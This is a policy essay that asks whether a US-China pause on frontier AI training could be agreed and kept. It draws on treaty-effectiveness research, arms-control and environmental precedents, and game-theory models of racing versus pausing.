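The broadest comparison group is all treaties. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic attempt to measure treaties' effects in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They looked for quantitative studies of individual treaties. Team member Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus in *Do International Treaties Work?* that they searched about 24,000 records and kept 224 studies. Only 82 of those, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail to combine.

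One study might measure child labour and another trade flows, so the team converted every result into a z-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its margin of uncertainty, and pooled the results by policy area. Trade and finance treaties had consistently positive effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction.

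Some treaties were even associated with harm. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, single out the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the studies associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic reward and face little penalty for ignoring them. If so, a government that planned to cheat on an AI pause might be among the most eager to sign.

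The team also compared four design features. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Enforcement here means penalties written into the treaty, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that, outside trade and finance, future treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort.

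That advice rests on very few treaties. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental ones. None of the other 28 treaties did. The finding about enforcement outside trade depends on those two environmental treaties, and the data contain no security treaty with enforcement. Trade treaties worked with or without enforcement, perhaps because each member gains from the trade itself, but a pause would require its members to give something up.

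The evidence on treaty size is more encouraging for a pause. Poirier said that treaties among fewer than about five countries seemed to do better than those with hundreds of members, possibly because small groups are more like-minded or hold their members to account. A pact between the United States and China would have only two members, though their governments are not like-minded.

Treaties also looked more effective when researchers evaluated them soon after signing. Poirier thinks the negotiations, with their publicity and contact between officials, may do more than the law that follows. But states may also sign when they have already decided to change, in which case researchers would be crediting the treaty for an earlier decision. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, defended the view that treaties restrain states but accepted that this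 selection bias is a "very real problem".

The review is a poor source for a single estimate of the odds that an AI treaty would work. "No measurable effect" can mean that a treaty failed or that too few people studied it well. The pooled result is an average, so it does not give the share of treaties that succeeded. The review also covers only treaties with more than two members, which leaves out the arms agreements between Washington and Moscow, the closest precedents for a US-China pause. It is still a good reason to doubt that a signed treaty will work by default. Looking at individual cases helps show what makes a treaty work.

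### The nuclear test moratorium and the 1963 treaty

The closest precedent for a pause between rival powers is the nuclear testing moratorium that began in 1958. On 31 March the Soviet Union said it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. In August President Eisenhower announced that American tests would stop on 31 October and invited the Soviets to talks in Geneva. Each side rushed through many tests before the moratorium began, much as AI companies might rush to finish large training runs before a pause.

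The nuclear testing moratorium lasted nearly three years, from November 1958 until September 1961, without a signed treaty or inspections. It survived a change of American president and France's first nuclear test in February 1960, which neither side could prevent.

The talks on a permanent ban went badly. The Americans wanted inspections, while the Soviets wanted to sign first and arrange verification later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. One reason the Soviets resisted inspections was that they had vastly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons they could deliver, and inspectors might have found out, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the talks collapsed for the rest of Eisenhower's term. Weapons designers in both countries kept asking to test. Some in the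 United States wanted to try out small battlefield weapons (Burr and Montford, 2003).

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. In October the Soviets set off a 50-megaton bomb, still the largest man-made explosion. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, still the record for a single year. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defence research organisation CNA, classes the moratorium as a success that later became a failure.

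The moratorium did well on three of the four standards: the two sides adopted it, they complied with it for 34 months, and it reduced fallout while it lasted. It did terribly on the fourth, exit, because both militaries had used the time to prepare new tests. The moratorium lasted longer than the two-year pause in the opening example, so a negotiator can fairly cite it as a precedent for that pause. It offers much less support for the halt that Barnett and Scher (2025) favour in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which they think might have to last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone.

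The same governments then reached a lasting treaty by banning fewer kinds of test. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. Public fear of fallout had pushed them to negotiate, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, and another 113 countries have signed since. Each side could detect an atmospheric test from far away, so the treaty needed no inspectors, but underground tests were easier to confuse with earthquakes.

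The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty was widely adopted and largely followed, and it kept a great deal of radioactive material out of the air. But it did little to slow the arms race, because testing moved underground, where it increased, according to EBSCO's summary of the treaty. An AI agreement could have a similar result if governments banned the kind of training they could easily observe and developers made the same progress another way.

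### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

President Kennedy hoped a test ban would stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. In March 1963, when four countries had them, he said at a press conference that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 did. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

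The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, deserves some of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology. About 190 states have joined. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and then joined in 1991.

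Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have complied with it, but Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes while they were members. North Korea used the treaty's exit clause, which requires three months' notice, and tested a bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

It is harder to say how much the treaty achieved. Kennedy was describing what might happen if policy failed, and some of the countries he had in mind might never have built a bomb. Others stopped for reasons outside the treaty. The United States protected West Germany and Japan through alliances, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up weapons work. It is reasonable to credit the treaty, the alliances and American pressure together with preventing a good deal of proliferation.

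It also helped that a country needs enriched uranium or plutonium to make a bomb, and that producing either takes large, specialised plants. And nuclear weapons earn no money, so governments could forbid them and still let companies sell electricity from reactors.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restrained countries that did not have the weapon. The five recognised nuclear powers promised only to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, and the world's arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s, when they reached about 70,000 warheads. The treaty is therefore a much better precedent for how the United States and China might keep other countries from building frontier AI than for how they might stop themselves.

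### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention looked like a bigger achievement when it opened for signature in 1972, because it banned a whole class of weapons for everyone. The United States had already ended its offensive programme in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for biological weapons when it had nuclear ones. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the treaty, which took effect in 1975.

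By then the Soviet Union was expanding its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected the truth but could not prove it. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

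The Biological Weapons Convention gave countries almost no means of checking whether others complied. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones in other areas of arms control since the Second World War, and the convention is not one of them. Members spent years negotiating a protocol to add inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose drug companies' secrets.

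Checking compliance would have been hard in any case. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, and a dangerous quantity of bacteria fits in a small building. Secrecy may also have increased suspicion, since some Soviet officials seem to have believed the Americans were cheating as well.

The convention clearly failed to secure compliance from at least one of its two most important members. Whether it backfired is less clear. It may have given the Soviet programme better cover and made other governments less vigilant, but Moscow might have built the same programme without a treaty. No state has since openly claimed a right to biological weapons, which has some value. The specific warning for AI is that a superpower signed the treaty, secretly violated it on an enormous scale, and got away with it for nearly two decades.

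### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and CFC production has since fallen by about 98 percent.

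The Climate Leadership Council notes in *An International Climate Success Story* that the first 46 countries to ratify the Montreal Protocol included all the major producers, among them the United States, France, Germany and Japan. Every country had joined by 2009. The council, which campaigns for a carbon fee, concludes that an agreement can start without most of the world as long as the countries that matter take part. That conclusion lends some support to proposals to begin an AI pause with two countries.

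Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol faced trade sanctions, while poorer members got later deadlines and money for new technology. Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) calls this binding agreement the decisive factor, since scientific papers did not persuade millions of shoppers to give up hairspray. Such enforcement is rare. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the U.S. Sometimes Supports International Treaty Enforcement* discusses two political scientists who list only five treaties with international enforcement, including the Montreal Protocol.

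The penalties worked partly because obeying was cheap. CFCs made up a small share of the business of DuPont, the largest producer, and the company could sell the replacements. The treaty at first required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s, and members tightened it as the science and the substitutes improved. Manufacturers moved first to HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, and then to HFCs, which do none. HFCs are very powerful greenhouse gases, according to E&E News' *How the Montreal Protocol helped save the climate*, so in 2016 the members agreed to reduce those as well.

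Violations can be detected by measuring banned chemicals in the air. After 2012, monitoring stations picked up an unexpected rise in emissions of one such chemical, CFC-11. Researchers traced much of it to eastern China, the Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell within a few years. Dreyfus, Montzka and colleagues (2023) expect the ozone layer to return to its pre-1980 condition by the middle of the century if countries comply.

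The Montreal Protocol is the only one of the five cases that does well on adoption, compliance and effect. It needs no plan for lifting its restrictions because nobody wants to go back to CFCs, whereas many people want to resume training frontier models after a pause.

### The recombinant DNA pause

The last case, recombinant DNA, most resembles the 2023 letter because scientists asked one another to stop. Recombinant DNA is genetic material that researchers have joined together from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. They feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease.

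As far as anyone knows, researchers complied with the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with safety rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and kept the most dangerous ones off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the experiments proved safer than many had feared.

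Of the five cases, this pause ended best. The scientists stopped for a specific reason, used the time to write rules, and resumed work under them. The pause's effect can't be measured, because the disaster they feared might never have happened even without it.

The pause was also unusually easy to keep. The field was small, most researchers knew one another, and a few public agencies paid for much of the work. Anyone who did a forbidden experiment would have struggled to publish it. There was hardly any money to be made, since Genentech, the first major company to use the technique, opened only in 1976. The rules came under strain in 1977, when a group at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for rat insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the authorities had not yet certified. The group later destroyed the clones and repeated the work with approved material.

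The pause covered only open science. While Western biologists debated safety at Asilomar, the Soviet Union was building an organisation to apply the new genetics to weapons.

### Which cases frontier AI resembles

The cases differ on several features that plausibly explain their results.

| Case | Who could break the agreement | Would others notice? | Substitute for what members gave up | Money at stake | Agreement on the harm |
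|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium and 1963 treaty | Three governments at first | In the air, yes; underground, often not | Underground tests, after 1963 | Little | Wide concern about fallout |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Dozens of states | Often, with inspections | Alliances and civilian reactors | Little for weapons | Broad |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Any state with a modern drug industry | Rarely | Nuclear weapons, for some | Little | Broad |
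| Montreal Protocol | A few chemical producers at first | Yes, after some delay | Other chemicals | Modest | Strong by 1987 |
| Recombinant DNA pause | A small research field | Usually, through publication | Safer experiments | Very little yet | Uncertain, but enough to stop |
| Frontier AI pause | A small number of developers | Depends on monitoring chips | Existing models and narrower tools | Very large | Disputed |

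One argument for grouping AI with the failures is that none of the five agreements asked companies to give up anything close to what a pause would cost AI developers and their investors. The scientists who paused their research in 1974 did so before their field had an industry, and DuPont could sell something else. President Trump has already ruled out regulation that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

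The record of earlier treaties is less encouraging for technologies with high military value. The great powers readily gave up weapons they thought they could do without, and they gave up atmospheric nuclear tests when they could continue testing underground. They did not stop improving the weapons they valued most. If governments come to see frontier AI as essential to their armed forces, the relevant precedents are the Soviet Union's secret germ weapons programme and the resumption of nuclear testing in 1961.

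A third difficulty is that the technology changes. A CFC molecule does the same damage today as it did in 1987, but a training run of a given size becomes more dangerous as methods improve. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose banning training above 10^24 operations and monitoring it above 10^22. To keep those limits effective, they would also restrict some research. Those restrictions would face the same problem as the Biological Weapons Convention, because an algorithm is even easier to hide than a laboratory.

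The opposite case begins with physical equipment, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Scher and colleagues would require inspectors wherever someone gathers more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025. In this respect AI is much more like nuclear material than germs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) accordingly treats the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, another treaty with inspectors, as the strongest precedents.

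There are also few countries to persuade, because most frontier development takes place in the United States and China. Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. On that estimate, a two-year pause could work with only those two countries, but a longer one would need the others too. The group expects nearly all of them to follow if Washington and Beijing lead. The Montreal Protocol grew in much the same way, although its members could offer substitutes for the chemicals it restricted.

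AI might have substitutes of its own, and companies with something else to sell have less reason to fight an agreement. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, discusses proposals to build narrower, less autonomous "tool" systems that deliver many of AI's benefits. He thinks the trade-offs will be harsher than supporters hope.

The last argument for optimism, the negotiator's, is that both sides lose if an AI system escapes control. A Soviet germ weapon, by contrast, was meant to harm the other side. A shared danger gives each government a selfish reason to comply, as ozone depletion did, but only if its leaders believe the danger is real. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that outperforms people at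 every task. This is alarming, but scientists agreed much more about CFCs by the time the members of the Montreal Protocol began to tighten it.

Carlsmith adds that forecasters may rely too much on the present political climate, because attitudes could change as AI transforms daily life. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the Second World War, the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about six trillion of today's dollars. This shows that governments can make an enormous effort when they feel threatened. It is weaker evidence that they would pause AI, because the Allies were trying to out-build an enemy, and a government frightened by AI might also try to out-build its rivals.

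Researchers who design AI agreements often borrow from several precedents at once. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals that combine features of the IAEA with those of bodies that regulate aviation or assess climate science. This is sensible for design, but it can mislead a forecaster. No past agreement had the NPT's inspectors, Montreal's penalties and Asilomar's way of ending a moratorium together, so the combination has no track record.

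The test moratorium seems the closest match for the US-China pause. It was temporary, it bound the leading powers themselves, and it concerned something their militaries wanted. The Montreal Protocol is a better guide to how an agreement could grow, and the NPT is a better guide to how its founders might keep other countries from acquiring the technology.

### What starting estimates come out

With so few cases, a simple percentage would be misleading, since one success in one case would give 100 percent. A common fix is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. After s successes in n cases, the estimated probability that the next case succeeds is (s + 1) / (n + 2). The table applies the rule to different sets of cases and criteria for success.

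| Comparison class | Cases | Test of success | Record | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts between rival powers | Test moratorium | Held for two years | 1 of 1 | 67% |
| Halts between rival powers | Test moratorium | Ended safely | 0 of 1 | 33% |
| Temporary halts of any kind | Test moratorium, DNA pause | Ended safely | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Weapons treaties | 1963 treaty, NPT, Biological Weapons Convention | Most powerful members largely obeyed | 2 of 3 | 60% |
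| All weapons agreements here | The same three and the test moratorium | Lastingly stopped the leading powers from developing the weapon | 0 of 4 | 17% |
| Limits on a product with few makers | Montreal Protocol | Reduced the harm | 1 of 1 | 67% |

The figures are rough. The rule assumes a 50 percent chance before counting any cases, so an estimate based on one case still largely reflects that assumption. All five cases are also famous, and a larger sample would include many forgotten agreements. Someone who starts from Hoffman and colleagues' result for security treaties would choose a figure near the bottom of the table or below it.

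Every estimate in the table also assumes that the governments have already agreed. Lists of past treaties leave out the proposals that governments never agreed to. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1955 the two countries discussed letting each other photograph military sites from the air, and Moscow rejected the idea within weeks. The United States also has one of the worst records of any country for ratifying human rights and environmental treaties, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, partly because its politicians fear losing sovereignty. A president can make some agreements without the Senate, as Eisenhower did with the moratorium, but his successor can drop them just as easily.

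If there is a 10 percent chance that the two governments agree to a pause, the chance that they agree and the pause then works would be about 2 to 7 percent. If the chance of agreement is 50 percent, the range is about 8 to 33 percent. The choice of cases and of the test changes the answer by a factor of four, and the guess about agreement changes it by a factor of five.

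## Whether rival states would agree to stop

Past treaties are a poor guide to whether Washington and Beijing would agree to a pause. A better guide is what each government would gain or lose by stopping. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help work this out. Many people who disagree about a pause have different games in mind.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

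If AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, racing is each state's best choice whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. The dilemma is named for two suspects whom police question separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both talk and end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. Two mathematicians at RAND, an American research organisation, devised the dilemma in 1950, according to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), which RAND also published.

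In a stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each should wait for the stag if he expects his partner to, and otherwise go after a rabbit. If AI development is a stag hunt, stopping is best for a state as long as its rival stops too.

A small example shows how the same two states can be in either game. Each chooses to pause or race. Let p be the chance that racing ends in a catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI system, which ruins both states, whoever caused it, so that each loses 10. A state that races alone gains an advantage worth 3, and the state it leaves behind loses 1. If both race, neither gains an advantage. If both pause, each gets 2, because it saves money and can develop AI more carefully later.

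| What happens | Payoff to the state | At p = 0.05 | At p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| It races while the other pauses | 3 − 10p | 2.5 | 1 |
| It pauses while the other races | −1 − 10p | −1.5 | −3 |
| Both race | −10p | −0.5 | −2 |

At p = 0.05, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival pauses, a state gets 2.5 by racing and 2 by pausing. If its rival races, it gets −0.5 by racing and −1.5 by pausing. Racing is better either way, so both states race and get −0.5, although each would get 2 if both paused.

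Once p rises above 0.1, a state that races alone gets less than the 2 it would get from a mutual pause. Neither state then wants to break the pause, and the game becomes a stag hunt. But mutual racing is also stable, because a state that stops alone still loses an extra 1.

The right choice now depends on what each state expects of the other. Suppose a government puts the danger at 20 percent (p = 0.2) and thinks its rival will pause with probability q. Pausing is worth 2q − 3(1 − q) on average, and racing is worth q − 2(1 − q), so pausing is better only if q is above one half. For other values of p, the threshold is 1/(10p). If a government puts the danger at 40 percent, pausing is better as long as it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is more than 25 percent.

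Agreement therefore needs both a perceived danger and some trust. Two governments will race if both put p at 0.05, even if they trust each other completely, and they will also race if both put p at 0.2 but each thinks there is only a 40 percent chance that the other will stop. One sceptical government can also prevent agreement. If one government puts p at 0.3 and the other at 0.05, the second will race whatever the first does, and the first, knowing this, will race too.

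In a prisoner's dilemma, negotiators have to change the payoffs, for instance by penalizing cheating, because both sides would still want to race after signing an agreement. In a stag hunt, they mainly have to convince each side that the other will stop. Carlsmith warns that expectations can be self-fulfilling here, because China has good reason to race if American officials keep announcing that it will obviously defect and that the United States will therefore defect first.

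### How much danger it takes

The 10 percent threshold in the example depends on the assumed payoffs. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more general version. If winning the race safely is worth W and a catastrophe is worth −D, a mutual pause becomes stable once the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D). The threshold is 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

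The post was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety campaigners. Ash had argued that nuclear deterrence is no model for AI because a state can build a bomb without using it, whereas building an uncontrollable AI is the same as using it. He said a state that kept its promise not to build would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly succeeded. Ash concluded that a pause makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. Under the post's formula, a 50 percent threshold is right only for someone who thinks a catastrophe would be only as bad as victory would be good.

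Ash's fear of losing raises the level of trust a pause requires. In the worked example, suppose the loss from being left behind is 3 instead of 1. A mutual pause still becomes stable at 10 percent, because a state that isn't left behind never suffers that loss. At p = 0.2, however, each government must be more than 75 percent confident in the other, up from 50 percent. This is a strong argument for demanding good assurance before signing, but it does not show that an agreement is impossible.

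Abraham and colleagues draw a similar line for the speed of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety, and acceleration by either adds a shared harm, c. The first country to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If x is the chance that a slower country still beats a faster one, the benefit of speeding up against a slow rival is (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this benefit is larger than c, and in a coordination game much like the stag hunt if it is smaller.

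Suppose first place is worth 10 more than second. If the slower country wins 20 percent of the time, speeding up raises a country's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, which is worth 3. The harm from the shared danger must then exceed 3 before restraint is stable. If the slower country wins 40 percent of the time, speeding up is worth only 1. An agreement can therefore become easier to sustain without anyone growing more afraid, if cheating gives less of a head start. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes comparing agreements by how little the first defector would improve its chance of winning. But in the RAND model, the slower option is careful development and someone always reaches AGI, so its result supports shared safety standards more directly than it supports a pause.

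*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a moratorium. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. It assumes that a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, its formulas imply that both states race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, in which pausing is each state's best choice only if the other also pauses. Above that, each does best by pausing even if the other races.

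The last result differs from the worked example, where pausing alone is never best, because the example assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Carlsmith notes that a second racer could add danger if the two projects can fail separately. If each project has an independent 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 36 percent. Racing alongside a rival is then worth −3.6, compared with −3 for pausing, so a state should stop even if it is sure the other won't.

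Other researchers have reached broadly similar conclusions. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) treats the race as a trust problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) found that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Together these papers refute the claim that rational states must always race. They are much weaker evidence that the actual governments will stop, because the researchers chose the payoffs and nobody has measured what either president believes.

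Roussel and colleagues try to fill this gap by citing signs that governments and the public see AI as more dangerous than they used to. For governments, they cite much the same events that Matthew Barnett did in 2023, but later American policy has partly undone those developments. They also cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said that superintelligence should be delayed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, which is good evidence of public sympathy.

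### What a game between two states leaves out

The worked example treats each state as one person who makes one choice against one equal rival. Real governments face more complications, some of which make agreement harder.

With more players, each has to trust more rivals. Suppose p is 0.2, a single racer would ruin the pause, and each rival has an independent 80 percent chance of stopping. With three rivals, the chance that all of them stop is about 51 percent, just enough to make pausing worthwhile. With four, it falls to about 41 percent, and racing is better. This favours starting with the United States and China, as long as no other country could soon take over the work.

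Companies within each state also have their own incentives. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms whose newest systems stay hidden until release. The longer a system stays hidden, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its competitors respond, and the more it gains by breaking a deal to slow down. Governments that want to maintain a pause would therefore have to watch what companies build internally as well as what they sell. Politicians also have shorter horizons than their countries, so a president who faces an election within four years may reject a deal that would benefit the country over twenty.

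Cooperation is usually easier when two states deal with each other year after year with no known end, because each can threaten to race forever if the other cheats once. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI weakens this threat, because its arrival ends the repeated interaction and the winner may have no punishment to fear. In their model, restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and when careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Leaders will probably take the danger most seriously when AGI looks close, which is also when the threat of future punishment deters them least.

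### The state that is behind

Most analysts think the United States is ahead in AI, and this imbalance matters to whether rival states would agree to stop. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a short dialogue that Scott Alexander published in 2026, the supporter of a pause argues that China has a stronger incentive to stop than the United States because China is losing the race. A pause would spare China a probable defeat, but by the same reasoning it would require the United States to give up a probable victory.

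Roussel and colleagues get nearly the opposite result. Suppose the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. With the other settings unchanged, their formulas predict that the leader will pause and the trailing state will race whenever a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. The leader can be careful because it will probably win anyway. The trailing state has its best chance of winning if it skimps on safety while the leader is careful. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

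A state that is behind in AI has a good reason to sign a pause, because it does better under a mutual freeze than in a race it expects to lose. Once the leader has stopped, though, the trailing state may do better still by secretly continuing. Being behind therefore makes a state more likely to agree to a pause but less likely to comply with it. An American negotiator should take Chinese interest in a pause seriously, but shouldn't treat it as proof that China would obey one.

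The United States and China could both want a pause and still reject each other's terms. If a pause stopped training but let both countries keep building chip factories and data centres, China could use the time to close the gap in compute. China would probably welcome such a pause, while the United States would probably insist on limiting chips too.

### Why governments might refuse

A government that doubts the danger may not fit either game. The worked example assumes that both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race even when p is zero. But a leader might expect large benefits from AI however many countries build it. If we add 4 to a state's payoff whenever it races, a mutual race at p = 0.05 is worth 3.5, compared with 2 for a mutual pause. Such a leader has no reason to negotiate, and inspections and penalties would not help. Carlsmith makes the same point about players who don't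 think the risk is real.

President Trump sounds as if he sees AI as a race to be won. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Some company leaders take the danger more seriously, but they don't conduct American foreign policy. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover or similar disaster at 10 percent or more.

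Better information about AI might not help as much as campaigners hope. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any government convinced enough of AI's power to fear it would also see that falling a few months behind could put it at a permanent disadvantage. In the worked example, a frightening briefing might lead an official to raise p from 0.05 to 0.3. If it also persuades her that the advantage from racing alone is worth 6 instead of 3, the net value of racing against a paused rival is 3, and she still prefers it to a mutual pause. Doubling the prize raises the value of p above which she would prefer a mutual pause from 0.1 to 0.4.

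Analysts disagree about how much a state would gain by winning the AI race. Rendall and colleagues cite some who think espionage would quickly erase any lead, and others who think even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures protecting a rival's nuclear forces. If these analysts are right, states have less reason to race. But a government may still race if it fears that AI could provide a decisive weapon.

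Many people benefit from the AI race, or at least from the belief in one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a widespread belief that a country must give up safety rules to win, summed up as "win first, tidy up later". This belief frees companies from oversight and gives politicians a simple patriotic story. Each country can then cite the other's lack of rules as a reason to remove its own. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would lose to China without it, but Congress rejected the ban.

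Abiri disputes the claim that deregulation makes a country safer. He notes that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months, so a country might permanently weaken its safety rules for a lead that lasts only months. He also argues that good rules can help innovation, citing a pilot in which 67 percent of participants said an American government framework for managing AI risks had streamlined their work. That figure supports modest regulation, but it is almost no help in judging a pause, because those participants could follow the framework and keep building.

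Evidence that leads in AI are short-lived can support either side of the debate over whether rival states would agree to a pause. If rivals catch up within months, a state that cheats may not stay ahead for long, which makes cheating less attractive. But a leader that pauses may also lose its advantage within months, which makes pausing more frightening, and politicians who already oppose a pause will probably mention only this risk.

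### Why they might agree anyway

Carlsmith puts numbers on the negotiator's argument that both sides lose if an AI system escapes control. In the example, a country faces a 50 percent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, the country has a reason to rush too. If the rival is willing to wait, rushing raises the country's own chance of extinction by 40 percentage points, and a leader who believed the numbers would find few political gains worth that risk.

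The two governments may also want superintelligence less than the talk of a race suggests. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race towards it. Katzke and Futerman describe the main American aim as a general lead in technology, which doesn't require building superintelligence. A pause limited to the most dangerous systems might then require both governments to give up less than a full stop would. However, in 2025 the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment, and the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, used this to argue against stopping.

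Great powers have also limited weapons they valued. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the closest precedent may be the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991. The treaty had a 15-year term and let either side withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. Such a clause makes signing less risky, because a government that suspects cheating can leave legally. Russia later suspended its participation in a successor treaty and accused the United States of breaking it.

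START shows that bitter rivals can agree on limits, even on weapons they consider essential. But it left each side with thousands of nuclear warheads, enough to deter the other if the treaty failed. A country that stopped short of superintelligence would have no comparable deterrent if its rival secretly built it. START is therefore a better precedent for a limit that leaves both sides with capable AI than for one that leaves either side exposed if the other cheats.

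### When a bilateral offer sounds unilateral

Public debate often doesn't reach these questions. In Alexander's dialogue, the supporter proposes that America negotiate a pause with China, with each side monitoring the other. The opponent replies that America can't stop alone because China would race ahead. The supporter repeats that both countries would stop and suggests several better objections, but the opponent gives the same answer each time.

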